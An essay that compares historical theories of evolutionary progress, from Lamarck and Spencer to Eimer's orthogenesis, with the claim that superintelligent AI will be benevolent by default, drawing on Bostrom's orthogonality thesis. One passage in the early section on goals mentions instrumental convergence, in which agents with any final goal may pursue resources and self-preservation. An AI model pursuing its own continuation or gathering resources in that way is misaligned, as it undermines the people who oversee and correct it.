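# Progress by default in theories of evolution and in expectations of benevolent superintelligence

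## What the two claims say and the terms they use

Many biologists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries believed that evolution, given enough time, raises life from lower forms to higher ones, and some believed that it does so by law. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer extended this law to everything. He set out to show that "this law of organic progress is the law of all progress", in a passage that *Sociological genealogy of a non-teleological concept of evolution* quotes. He held that the Earth, living things, governments and languages all change from the simple to the complex, and that this change is what progress is.

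The more recent claim, benevolence by default, is that greater intelligence tends towards goodness, so an AI far more capable than any human would develop good values without special effort by its makers. Some proponents expect such an AI to discover moral truths and act on them, while others think moral sensitivity comes with learning in general.

Both claims start from a change that people can observe (species alter, machines grow more capable) and add that the change brings improvement. Biologists had given up most theories of evolutionary progress by the middle of the twentieth century, although the argument has never quite ended. *Evolutionary Progress* (2012) describes some biologists to whom progress in the history of life seems undeniable, and others who think it requires value judgements that have no place in a science. The second claim matters because, as Dung points out in *Is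 superintelligence necessarily moral?*, if a superintelligence necessarily has good goals, nobody needs to worry about harm from it.

### Evolution in brief

Offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, partly because of mutation. A mutation is a change in the DNA that an organism passes on, often a copying error. Suppose a mutation gives a few seals slightly broader flippers, and those seals swim further for food and raise more pups than their neighbours. The pups inherit the broader flippers, and after many generations most of the population has them. This process, in which heritable variants become more common because their carriers leave more offspring, is called natural selection. A lineage is a line of descent, such as these seals with their ancestors and descendants.

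Darwin treated variation as undirected. Modern biologists use the word narrowly, to mean that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Some mutations do occur more often than others regardless of their usefulness, which biologists call mutation bias. Evolution involves no scale from lower to higher organisms, and it produced tapeworms as well as eagles. The word "evolution" has caused some confusion about this. The National Center for Science Education, an American organisation, explains that the word once meant a predetermined series of changes, like the stages of an embryo, which Darwin's theory does not include.

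### Intelligence, goals and moral judgement

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in practically all intellectual tasks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which amounts to being good at getting whatever one wants. To show how narrow this definition is, he borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be an impeccable planner and therefore highly intelligent.

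Someone who takes intelligence to include good judgement about what is worth wanting can make benevolence by default nearly true by definition. But they will then need another word for a machine that is only very good at achieving its goals, which is the kind of machine people worry about.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom mentions tax returns, which most people file only as a means of staying out of trouble. Staying out of trouble may serve a further purpose, and the chain ends at a final goal. Claims about a machine's good values are claims about its final goals, because a machine that was kind only as a means to another goal would stop being kind when kindness no longer served that goal. Bostrom also claims that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.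 He calls this instrumental convergence.

Two terms come from moral philosophy. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, torturing people for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily gives a person some reason or motive to do it. On this view, a woman who sincerely judges that she ought to visit a sick friend has some reason or motive to go because of that judgment alone.

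Internalism has stronger and weaker forms. In the strong form that Dung describes, the link between judgement and motive holds for anyone who makes the judgement. In conditional internalism, it holds only for those who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, which an AI system might not meet. Realism and internalism are separate views, so a realist can believe that a person may know the moral truth and be entirely unmoved by it. Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which is a problem for any case for benevolent machines that needs both views.

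### Direction and improvement

"Progress" is the hardest of these terms, and the geneticist Francisco Ayala did the most to analyse it, in a series of writings that began in 1974. Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala*, explain that he distinguished progress from change in general, from evolution, which is change that continues over a long time, and from a trend, which is a sustained change over time in some measured feature. All progress involves these, but none of them is necessarily progress. A trend counts as progress only if later members of the sequence are better than earlier ones in that feature. In CARTA's *Human Evolution and Progress*, an abstract for a research centre on human origins, Ayala says the definition has a descriptive part, that directional change has taken place, and an evaluative part, that the change is an improvement.

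Ayala points out that bacteria can make all their own components while humans depend on other organisms. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* makes all twenty of the standard amino acids from which cells build proteins, while humans make eleven and have to eat the other nine. A biochemist can establish these numbers, and a sceptic can repeat the work. If our remote single-celled ancestors also made all twenty, the number has fallen along the human lineage, which is a directional change.

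The lineage has got worse if the standard is self-sufficiency, but arguably better if the standard is economy, since an animal with a good diet wastes nothing on making what its food supplies. Counting more amino acids can't settle which standard to apply. *Science and Progress* divides the task into first finding an objective feature by which to order things, and then deciding which end of the order counts as improvement. In *Evolutionary Success*, McShea (2023) makes a similar point about the word "success", which is a value term and so implies a standard.

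Ayala thought talk of progress could still be meaningful. "Better" could mean better at something, with no suggestion of moral goodness, and he considered efficiency, abundance and complexity as things that might increase. He thought an organism's ability to obtain and process information about its surroundings was among the most meaningful standards. Humans rank first by that standard, though they rank below *E. coli* by the amino-acid count. The choice is defensible, but a standard that puts the chooser's own species first invites some suspicion.

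De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, keeps the two-part definition and defends the use of "better" within evolutionary theory. She argues that a trait can perform its function better or worse as long as the environment poses the same problem. For example, thicker shells protect better against predators, and in a long-running laboratory experiment, later generations of *E. coli* grow faster and use resources more efficiently than earlier ones. In a review titled *Silvia De Cesare, Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, Gatti (2026) replies that the account risks presupposing the ranking it is meant to justify, because it already treats efficiency as a value.

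Even if De Cesare is right, the value she defends has no ethical content. Becoming "better at something" is enough for evolutionary progress, but benevolence by default requires a machine to be "morally good". A machine could surpass all its predecessors at every measurable task without meeting that standard.

### Orthogenesis and progressionism

Ayala's distinction also separates two theories that people often confuse. Progressionism is the view that life as a whole tends to rise towards higher or better forms, so it includes both direction and improvement. Orthogenesis includes only direction. It is the view that causes inside the organism make variation within a group run in a set direction, whether or not the result is useful.

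The German zoologist Theodor Eimer, who popularised the word "orthogenesis" in 1898, wrote that organisms develop in definite directions "without the least regard for utility" (quoted in *Orthogenesis and “Runaway Evolution”*). The textbook example was the Irish elk, an extinct giant deer whose antlers measured up to three and a half metres across and weighed up to 40 kilograms. On the orthogenetic explanation, an internal trend enlarged the antlers until the species died out, so the trend did not lead to improvement. Eimer also rejected the Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli's idea that organisms contain a drive towards perfection. *The telomeric sync model of speciation* quotes Eimer's statement that his own "inward causes" had nothing to do with such a drive.

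Progressionism and orthogenesis sometimes overlapped. Wilhelm Haacke, who coined "orthogenesis" in 1893, coupled it with a tendency towards increasing perfection, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later combined directed evolution with a spiritual destination. But most supporters of orthogenesis did not think evolution was improving anything, and by about 1910 most were looking for a physical cause of directed variation. Evidence against one theory is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other. Benevolence by default resembles progressionism because it predicts improvement, but it also shares with orthogenesis the idea that the cause lies inside the thing that changes.

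### Possible, likely, by default or necessary

The claim that intelligence leads to goodness and the claim that evolution leads upward can each be understood in the same four ways.

| Strength of claim | About evolution | About superintelligence | Compatible with the orthogonality thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Evolution can produce higher forms | A superintelligence could have good values | Yes |
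| Likely | Higher forms will probably appear | A superintelligence will probably have good values | Yes |
| By default | Higher forms appear unless something prevents them | Good values appear without special effort to instil them | Yes |
| Necessary | Higher forms must appear | No superintelligence could lack good values | No |

Hardly anyone disputes the first row. The second and third are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. If good values are likely only because developers work very hard to instil them, they are not the default. They could also be the default and still be unlikely, if most developers deliberately trained their systems for something else. Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's description of the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Believers in benevolence by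 default expect good values to be a tendency of that kind.

It also matters which outcome the claim is about. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould famously argued that replaying the history of life would not produce a living world like ours. Yet Moya and Latorre report that he did not deny that some increase in complexity was inevitable once life had begun with very simple organisms. Gould therefore saw greater complexity as nearly inevitable, but any particular complex creature, including humans, as an accident.

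The last column of the table concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The thesis says "almost" because a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis allows for a superintelligence that cares only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

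This is a claim about what is possible, so it contradicts only the fourth row. If one paperclip-maximising superintelligence is possible, superintelligences are not necessarily good. The claim does not cover how often one would arise. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

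Dung makes the same distinction when he discusses the philosopher Peter Railton. In 2020 Railton suggested that the capacity to respond to moral considerations might be bound up with general intelligence, so that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Dung reads this as an argument that systems which develop superintelligence would acquire moral abilities by default. He says the argument is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but conflicts with its spirit, because a superintelligence would then very likely have good goals. The orthogonality thesis therefore leaves open which final goals a superintelligence would acquire, and that depends on how people build and train it.

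## Progress as a law of nature, from Lamarck to Teilhard de Chardin

A naturalist in 1860 had good reasons to believe that life had progressed. The oldest vertebrate fossils then known were all fish. Reptiles first appeared in later rocks, followed by mammals and finally humans. Geologists accepted this order whether or not they believed in evolution, so nobody could dismiss it as an evolutionist's invention.

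Embryos appeared to follow the same order. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel argued in 1866 that a developing animal passes quickly through the forms of its ancestors. A human embryo, for example, has a tail for some weeks, and its neck has folds like those that become gills in a fish. Observers with microscopes could see an embryo advance by regular steps from a single cell to a complicated body. If it was repeating the history of its species, that history had presumably advanced by regular steps too.

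The success of physics strengthened the case for a law of progress. Newton had explained falling apples and orbiting planets with one law of gravitation, and many astronomers thought the solar system had condensed from a cloud of gas. If planets, embryos and species all developed from simple beginnings, perhaps one law covered them all.

The fossil order has held up, since fish did appear before mammals. But it shows only when each group first appeared, and fish survived after mammals evolved. The argument from embryos was weaker. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had pointed out in 1828 that the embryos of different animals resemble one another, but not one another's adults. A human embryo never has working gills. An embryo also grows towards a form that its parents have already reached, while a species has no existing form to develop towards.

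### Lamarck's ladder and Chambers's law

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's *Zoological Philosophy* (1809) set out one of the first full theories of evolution. Lamarck arranged the animals in fourteen classes and held that nature had produced them in order, from the simplest to the mammals. He thought that some cause constantly tends to make living things more complex, but that circumstances disturb this trend, because a change in an animal's surroundings changes its needs and therefore its habits. He held that an organ grows with use and shrinks with disuse, and that offspring inherit these changes.

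In Lamarck's theory, only the tendency to complexity drives progress. Use and disuse adapt an animal to its surroundings, which may make it simpler. Lamarck wrote that animals would form a perfectly regular series if they had all always lived in the same water at the same depth. Because they had not, he found a progression only among the large groups, and *Zoological Philosophy* states that species and genera do not show it. This makes the theory hard to test, because any group that doesn't fit the progression can be explained by its circumstances.

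Lamarck chose the human body as his standard of perfection and ranked other animals by their distance from it. He placed whales last among the mammals, partly because they have no hind feet and swallow without chewing, though they would have ranked higher by swimming ability. He believed that simple creatures still exist because nature keeps generating new ones from lifeless matter, and these start again at the bottom.

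Robert Chambers, an Edinburgh publisher, brought the idea of progress by law to a much larger public. He published *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* anonymously in 1844, and it sold tens of thousands of copies. It described a single course of development from a cloud of gas to human beings. Chambers suggested that an embryo occasionally develops a little further than its parents did, so that a mother gives birth to the next higher type. To explain why nobody had seen this happen, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Charles Babbage, whose calculating machine could count upwards in ones for a very long time and then switch to a different series. An observer would suspect a fault or a miracle, although the maker had set the change from the start.

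The example shows that a law could produce rare and sudden change, but it is not evidence that such a law exists. Chambers also wondered whether humans were the last step. He imagined successors "purer in feeling, more powerful in device and act", but gave no reason why the two improvements should occur together.

### Spencer's general law

Herbert Spencer tried to supply such reasons, and he had a very large audience. *Herbert Spencer and 'Inevitable' Progress*, in History Today, reports that more than a million volumes of his writings were in print at the height of his influence.

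In *Progress: Its Law and Cause* (1857), Spencer complained that people judge progress by its effect on human happiness. He proposed to find out what progress is in itself, "apart from our interests". He took his answer from von Baer's embryology. A germ begins as a uniform substance, and its parts become steadily more different from one another until it has tissues and organs. Spencer called this a change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous. He extended this law to everything, including the division of labour and the development of music from the beating of sticks to grand opera.

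Spencer explained progress by the principle that every force produces more than one change. Lighting a candle, for instance, produces heat, light and a rising column of hot gas, and each of these has further effects. Effects therefore multiply, and the world grows more complicated. He hoped this principle would explain progress as Newton's gravitation had explained Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

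Spencer was more careful about fossils than his reputation suggests. He thought the facts as a whole pointed towards growing variety, but called them so fragmentary that every conclusion was open to dispute. He also expected that most new varieties would be no more complex than their ancestors, and that some would be simpler. Even so, the essay ends by calling progress "a beneficent necessity". Spencer had set human interests aside at the start and had given no reason to think that a greater variety of parts is good for anybody. A modern army, for example, has far more specialised parts than a raiding party and can kill far more people.

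### The argument that evil must disappear

Spencer had given his reasons for the word "beneficent" six years earlier. Spencer, in *Social Statics* (1851), argued that humanity must become morally perfect, and his argument is the closest nineteenth-century counterpart to benevolence by default. Nobody has to design the good outcome, because living in society produces it. He admitted that history alone could not establish this. Past improvement makes future improvement "a plausible speculation", he wrote, and certainty requires a law that keeps the improvement going. He then listed his steps and invited anyone who disagreed to find the error. In paraphrase, they are:

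1. All imperfection is unfitness to the conditions of existence.
2. Unfitness consists in having too much of some faculty, or too little.
3. A faculty is excessive if the conditions do not give it full exercise, and deficient if they demand more than it can do.
4. In living things, a faculty shrinks when it lacks exercise and grows when circumstances make heavy demands on it.
5. As long as any excess or deficiency remains, the shrinking and growing continue.
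6. In the end all excess and deficiency disappear, and all imperfection disappears with them.

Spencer's conclusion is a moral one because of a further premise he had just argued for. Life in society requires people to have only those desires that they can satisfy without stopping others from satisfying theirs. Our ancestors lived by predation and had to sacrifice the welfare of others to their own. We still carry some of their character, and Spencer thought this remnant caused all the wrongs that people do one another. As people adapt to society the remnant fades, and "so surely must man become perfect".

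Spencer's argument first goes wrong when he defines imperfection as unfitness, because this makes any trait good as long as it suits the surroundings, however bad they are. His examples of unfitness include a mother who mourns her lost child. A mother who had adapted completely would presumably not mourn, and few people would think better of her for it. He also says that predatory humans suited their original conditions, so by his definition their cruelty was not an imperfection at the time.

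Treating unfitness as too much or too little of a faculty makes it look easier to correct than it is. A man who falls overboard drowns because he has no ability to breathe water, not because he has a weak one that practice would improve. Spencer's own first example of unfitness is a shrub that sickens in poor soil or dies in a cold climate. Death removes unfitness as thoroughly as adaptation does, so unfitness can disappear without anything improving.

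The claim about exercise is true within a single life, as in Spencer's example of the blacksmith's arm. But exercise can change the nature of a whole people only if children inherit its effects. Spencer, like Lamarck, assumed that they do. The German biologist August Weismann attacked that assumption in the 1880s, and most biologists eventually abandoned it.

Even if Spencer had been right about inheritance, moral progress would not necessarily follow, because exercise strengthens bad traits as well as good ones. He himself says that a passion grows by indulgence and that a disregarded conscience becomes inert. In a society that rewards trickery, people will become more practised at it.

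The last two steps also contain a mathematical gap, because a quantity can shrink for ever without vanishing. If each generation removes a tenth of the remaining unfitness, the fraction left after *n* generations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35 per cent after ten generations and 12 per cent after twenty, but never zero.

The premise about society is the least secure. It describes the desires everyone would need for everyone to be satisfied, which is different from what society rewards in each person. For example, a liar can do well in a community of trusting people. Each person's conditions of existence also include other people, so those conditions change as people do, and there may be no fixed state to adapt to.

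Spencer said his conclusion was as certain as the inference that all men will die. He said we draw that inference from an immense number of past deaths, but there are no past cases of a species becoming morally perfect.

Spencer saw some of this himself. In the revised *Social Statics* of 1892, he dropped the numbered steps and changed the chapter's title from "The Evanescence of Evil" to "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil". He let most of the argument stand but added a note saying that its conclusions "should be largely qualified". He expected changes in climate and land to keep forcing people to migrate and adapt again. The pressure to adapt would also weaken as people approached complete adaptation, so they could reach it "only in infinite time".

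Spencer also conceded in the note that peoples who live miserable lives in bad habitats cannot become "satisfactory types" by any amount of adaptation. This concession is the most damaging, because if complete adaptation to a bad place gives a bad result, fitness and goodness are different things, and the argument fails at its first step.

### Darwin's two minds

Darwin never settled on one view of progress. In his copy of *Vestiges* he wrote a reminder never to use the words "higher" and "lower", but he used both in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Near the end of that book he says that natural selection works only for the good of each being, and so "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection". Elsewhere in it he says he believes in "no law of necessary development". In later editions he added that natural selection "does not necessarily include progressive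 development", and asked what an earthworm or an intestinal worm would gain from being highly organised.

These sentences are easier to reconcile if "higher" means better at competing. Darwin thought that later species had beaten earlier ones in the race for life and were higher to that extent. He predicted that British animals and plants set free in New Zealand would exterminate many native ones, and added that the most skilful naturalist could not have foreseen this by examining the species of the two countries. On this view progress is a common result of competition, but it has no goal and no moral content, since a rat that wipes out a flightless bird is "higher" in the same sense.

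### Huxley's reply

The biologist T. H. Huxley defended Darwin in public for three decades and was Spencer's friend for much of that time. The friendship suffered in 1888, when an article by Huxley made Spencer "very angry". *Jungle versus Garden* reports that Spencer later accused him of "ethical nihilism".

Huxley set out his position most fully in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He agreed that our moral feelings had evolved, but so had our immoral ones, and "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Knowing how both kinds of feeling evolved gives us no new reason to prefer one to the other.

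He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which suggests "best" and so takes on a moral flavour. Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

Huxley thought that humans had risen partly through cunning and ferocity, qualities they share with "the ape and the tiger". Civilised people call these qualities sins and punish many of the resulting acts as crimes. The struggle for existence rewards self-assertion, but ethical conduct requires self-restraint and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley therefore argued that ethical progress depends on combating what he called the cosmic process, the struggle that had produced us. He saw no limit to what intelligence and common effort might achieve, but he expected our evolved nature to remain a powerful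 enemy as long as the world lasts.

The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*. He feared that humanity would probably lose if it fought the whole of nature. Spencer asked what ethical people were a product of, if not of the cosmic process. Huxley had conceded this point in a note to the lecture. He wrote that, strictly speaking, the ethical process is part of evolution, just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. He mentioned beehives and animal societies, where individuals already give up some of their self-will.

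The American philosopher John Dewey took this further in an 1898 essay also titled *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that a gardener uses some natural forces to control others, rather than fighting nature as a whole. He added that the conditions of human life include other people, so the fittest person may well be a cooperative one.

These replies weaken Huxley's view that morality is in conflict with nature, but not his argument about justification, which doesn't depend on where our moral feelings came from. Even if evolution had produced nothing but kindness, that wouldn't explain why kindness is good.

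### What Spencer's defenders can say

Spencer's defenders can fairly object that he already knew the point Huxley made with his lichens. Spencer had coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and *Mr. Martineau on Evolution* (1872) explains that he chose "fittest" because the survivors are often not the better ones. Greater strength or intelligence reduces fertility, he argued, so a species that doesn't need them benefits from losing them. This was his explanation for why so many parasites are degraded forms of higher types, and he believed that parasites outnumbered all other animal species put together. He did not think that evolution always brings improvement, and he based his hopes for morality on the particular conditions of social life.

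A modern defender could also drop the claim that acquired characters are inherited. People pass on habits, laws and customs by teaching them, and a child who has not inherited honesty can still learn it. Dewey's point also helps, since people who live together have reasons to reward cooperation. This is probably how some societies become more just. But the outcome then depends on what each society teaches and rewards, and slave-owning societies taught obedience to slaves and mastery to their owners. The revised argument therefore supports only a tendency to progress under good institutions, whereas Spencer had promised that progress was certain under any institutions.

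Calling the outcome good also requires a standard. In 1851 Spencer took his from the belief that God intends the greatest happiness, rather than from his law of adaptation. He thought every civilised person shared this belief.

### The return of a goal

Huxley had treated evolution as having no moral purpose, and so did most of the biologists who built the modern theory in the 1930s and 1940s. Some twentieth-century scientists still argued that it had a direction or a goal. In *Nomogenesis, or Evolution Determined by Law* (1922), the Russian zoologist and geographer Lev Berg argued that evolution largely unfolds what is already present in organisms, much as an embryo develops, and that natural selection does little more than remove the abnormal. His evidence included similar features that arose separately in unrelated groups, and advanced features that appeared early in simple ones. He also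 thought that purposeful response is a basic property of life. Berg's theory had much in common with the orthogenesis of Eimer and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn, but he claimed that laws governed more of evolution than they did.

Similar features need an explanation, and selection can often give one. It favoured similar shapes in sharks and dolphins because water resists both in the same way. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist who helped build the modern theory of evolution, objected that in theories like Berg's nothing really new ever happens. Such theories also make it hard to understand why most species that have ever lived have died out, if evolution unfolds according to a plan.

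Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave evolution an explicit destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, he argued that matter becomes more conscious as its organisation becomes more complex. Atoms lead to cells, cells to animals with nervous systems, and those animals to human thought, which now covers the planet in a layer he called the noosphere. Teilhard expected human minds to draw together, through love as well as knowledge, until they converge in a final unity, the Omega Point. He identified Omega with God and believed it already exists and draws the world towards itself. The idea of the noosphere later appealed to writers about technology.

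The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, a friend of Teilhard's, thought the book was religious mysticism that Teilhard had mistaken for science. Simpson had looked for progress in the fossil record and found many kinds, none of them universal. He wrote in 1949 that the process that produced man "did not have him in mind". Complex brains have evolved in a few lineages, while most of life has stayed small and brainless, so an account of evolution that runs from atoms to philosophers leaves out most of what has evolved.

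Dobzhansky, who was religious, was much more sympathetic to Teilhard. He admired the attempt to find meaning in evolution, and he pointed out that Teilhard also described evolution as "groping", a blind trying of every possibility, which is quite close to natural selection. But he rejected Teilhard's claim that evolution is directed from within, because blind trying can fail.

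## Orthogenesis: the case for variation with a built-in direction

By 1900, before Teilhard wrote, many biologists had concluded from studying butterflies, ammonites and fossil mammals that something inside organisms directs their evolution. Unlike Teilhard, they had no interest in a cosmic destination. Their theory, orthogenesis, appealed to them because natural selection seemed to leave a great deal unexplained.

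### What natural selection had left unexplained

Many features that distinguish species have no obvious use. Theodor Eimer, who taught zoology at Tübingen, collected examples for decades. Some flea beetles are only two millimetres long, and their species differ in wrinkles and pits visible only through a magnifying glass. Eimer once picked up several hundred snails of one species within a few paces by a roadside at Bordighera in Italy. His student Maria von Linden found 53 varieties of banding among them, and Eimer asked what advantage there could be in all 53. He remembered reading that an English supporter of natural selection thought the stripes protected snails from grazing sheep by making them look like grass.

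August Weismann, the strongest defender of selection, believed that it had shaped practically every trait. Yet he admitted in *On Germinal Selection as a Source of Definite Variation*, a lecture of 1895, that anyone could say whether a variation was useful "in scarcely a single actual instance in nature." For example, frogs lay a great many eggs and do not become more numerous, so they presumably need to lay that many. But nobody knew exactly how many eggs they laid, or whether the frog population was rising or falling. Weismann also noted that biologists' opinion of selection was apparently declining, more than thirty years after Darwin had proposed it.

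However, a trait may have a use that nobody has found. In the 1950s the British zoologists Arthur Cain and Philip Sheppard studied a banded snail that Eimer had also mentioned, and found that thrushes ate more of the individuals that stood out against their background. Even a truly useless trait is evidence only against selection, and doesn't show that variation runs in a set direction, because a useless trait could also change in no particular direction. Fifty-three varieties on one roadside are an awkward example for the view that variation takes only a few directions, although Eimer thought they were all connected because they arose when bands merged or dropped out.

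Another difficulty concerned beginnings. The English zoologist St George Mivart argued in 1871 that selection could not explain the first stages of a useful organ, because an organ that has barely begun to form is no help to anybody. Eimer made this his main objection. Selection can preserve only what is already useful, he said, so something else must bring a trait to that point. Darwin replied that an organ could start out with a different function, as when a fish's swim bladder became a lung. (Biologists now think the lung came first, but the general point stands.)

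The largest gap was the origin of variation. Darwin compared selection to an architect who must build with uncut stones that have fallen from a cliff. Natural laws determine the shape of each stone but have nothing to do with the building. Darwin concluded that variation, though indispensable, is far less important than selection. Eimer quoted this passage as the exact opposite of his own view. He thought the stones came in only a few shapes, which determined most of what anyone could build.

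Weismann answered by comparing evolution to a railway, in which possible variations are the tracks, the cause of variation is the locomotive, and usefulness is the driver who decides whether the train goes to Berlin or Paris. The two men disagreed about how many tracks there were. Weismann thought that an extremely large number led out of every form of life, so the driver had plenty to decide. If there is only one track, the driver can do little except stop the train. Neither man could determine how many variations were possible, because biologists did not yet understand heredity. Gregor Mendel had published his experiments on peas in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed them until 1900. Bowler (2017), in *Alternatives to Darwinism in the early twentieth century*, suggests that disputes over the nature of variation drove much of the debate between Darwinians and their rivals.

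### Nägeli's perfecting principle

The botanist Carl Nägeli tried to explain the direction of variation by physics. He had argued since the 1860s that selection could not account for features such as the arrangement of leaves around a stem, which differ between plants with no apparent effect on survival. He published his full theory in German in 1884.

Nägeli begins *A Mechanico-Physiological Theory of Organic Evolution*, an English version of his own summary, with crystals. When a dissolved substance solidifies, its molecules arrange themselves in a regular shape without outside guidance. Nägeli thought that protein molecules similarly formed minute crystal-like bodies, each surrounded by a film of water, and that these bodies clumped together into living matter. In one part of that matter, which he called the idioplasm, the bodies lined up in ordered groups, and each group determined some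 feature of the organism. The idioplasm therefore had roughly the role that biologists now assign to DNA.

In Nägeli's theory, the direction came from the way the idioplasm grew. New particles could enter only where the existing arrangement allowed, and their arrival changed the forces between the groups, which produced another arrangement. Nägeli believed that this cycle would make the idioplasm, and organisms with it, more complex for as long as life lasted. He called this the "automatic perfecting process". Food and climate hardly affected it, but influences that acted in the same way for a very long time could shape the details and so fit a plant to its surroundings. Like Lamarck, he therefore explained complexity by one cause and adaptation by another.

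Nägeli also had an answer to the problem of how an organ could begin to evolve before it was useful. He held that a new group of particles formed very slowly and usually had no effect until it was complete. A lineage could carry an unfinished organ in its idioplasm for many generations, and the organ would not need to be useful because it would not yet exist in the body. This was ingenious, but it meant that nobody could observe the most important stage of evolution.

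The word "perfecting" also implies improvement, but Nägeli's forces add complexity, and he gives no physical reason why a more complex plant should be better. He compared the process to entropy, which physicists had found to increase in any isolated system. Physicists could calculate changes in entropy from measurements of heat and temperature, but nobody could measure the state of an idioplasm.

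Nine years after Nägeli's book, Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" from the Greek for "straight" and "origin". He called the accompanying tendency towards perfection "epimorphism". Eimer dropped this tendency when he adopted the word "orthogenesis".

Eimer also relied less on internal causes than his reputation suggests. He thought that climate and food set change in motion, and that the organism's physical and chemical constitution determined its direction. In the same way, heat melts butter but hardens an egg. He called this process organic growth. Because he believed that offspring inherit these changes, he could treat the evolution of a species as a continuation of the growth of its members.

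### Eimer's butterflies

Eimer presented his case in September 1895 at a congress of zoologists in Leiden. Weismann, his former teacher, had spoken three days earlier and, according to Eimer, had discussed the butterfly evidence without naming him. Eimer replied with Weismann in the audience. An English version appeared in 1898 as *On orthogenesis*, subtitled "and the impotence of natural selection in species formation".

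His argument had started with the wall lizards of Capri, which he studied in the 1870s. He found that their markings fell into four types: lengthwise stripes, spots, cross-stripes and plain colour. He then found the same types in the swallowtail butterflies of the genus *Papilio* and arranged these in a series, starting with the scarce swallowtail and its relatives, whose pale wings carry dark stripes roughly parallel to the body. In other species the stripes have partly broken up, joined together or faded, and the series ends with species of nearly uniform colour.

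Eimer noticed that unusual individuals of one species often resembled the normal form of the next species in the row, and he concluded that the row showed the order in which the species had evolved. In his view, butterflies had begun with lengthwise stripes and passed through spots and cross-stripes towards plain colour, and a new species formed when some members of a group stopped at one stage while others went on. He found the same sequence in fish, lizards, mammals and snails, and took it for a general law. The entomologist Karl Escherich reported the same sequence in a genus of blister beetles. He also found that the positions of the spots on their wing cases were related to those of the main breathing tubes, which suggested that anatomy had some influence on the pattern.

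Eimer could find no use for most of these patterns, so he ruled out selection as their cause. *Orthogenesis and “Runaway Evolution”* quotes him as writing that if only "a few definite tendencies of evolution predominate then they shape the organic world". Selection would then do little except remove what was harmful.

This was careful work, but inferring a history from a row rests on several assumptions. One is that a smooth row reflects descent. Kitchen spoons sorted by size also form a smooth series, from teaspoon to ladle, without descending from one another. Ten butterfly species can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and if a naturalist picks the smoothest, its smoothness is partly a result of that choice.

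Eimer's butterflies were also all alive at the same time, so none of them was the ancestor of another. A living species may have kept the pattern of a distant ancestor, but showing this requires separate evidence. A branching family can contain just as many intermediate forms as a single line of descent.

Even a perfectly graded series doesn't show which end came first. Eimer's could be read backwards, from plain butterflies to striped ones. He put stripes first mainly because of the markings on young animals. Young eels, for instance, have lengthwise stripes, and young pike are striped before they become spotted. If growing animals repeat the history of their species, as Haeckel had claimed, stripes came first. But a butterfly emerges from its pupa with its adult wings, which never have a juvenile pattern. Eimer acknowledged that insects of this kind lack the early stages of marking. He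 therefore had to infer the direction of his butterfly series largely from fish and lizards.

Even if he was right about the history, we still wouldn't know the cause, because selection that favoured darker wings for thousands of generations could produce the same series. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to examine whole broods before selection had acted on them and see whether the offspring varied mainly in one direction.

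Eimer's best evidence on this point came from experiments with temperature. He had predicted that naturalists would produce particular varieties "with the thermometer in hand", and several did so by warming or chilling pupae. Some of the adults looked like varieties from warmer or colder countries. This is evidence that a developing wing produces some patterns more readily than others. The experiments don't show that offspring inherit the change, or that wings can vary in only a few ways.

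Weismann objected in Leiden that Eimer's rules held only within small groups, and often not even for a whole genus, but Eimer denied this. The dead-leaf butterflies of the genus *Kallima* are harder for Eimer to explain. On each side, a dark line like the midrib of a leaf crosses the underside of both wings, and its two parts meet when the insect rests with its wings closed. Selection by birds explains why they meet, whereas it would be a remarkable coincidence if wings grew by a law unrelated to usefulness.

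### Fossils in a straight line

Fossils, unlike living butterflies, can be placed in order of age because older rocks normally lie beneath younger ones. For this reason palaeontologists became the most persistent supporters of orthogenesis.

The American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt worked on ammonites, extinct relatives of squid that lived in chambered shells. An ammonite enlarged its shell by adding to the open end, so the adult shell still has the young one at its centre. A palaeontologist can break off the outer coils and see how the animal grew. Hyatt found that many shells began smooth, acquired ribs and keels, and became smoother again in old age.

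From the 1860s, he argued that whole groups of ammonites had gone through the same stages. Early members were simple, later ones were tightly coiled and ornate, and the last became smooth or started to uncoil. He also thought that features which appeared late in an ancestor's life appeared earlier and earlier in its descendants, until young animals had features that their ancestors had developed only in old age.

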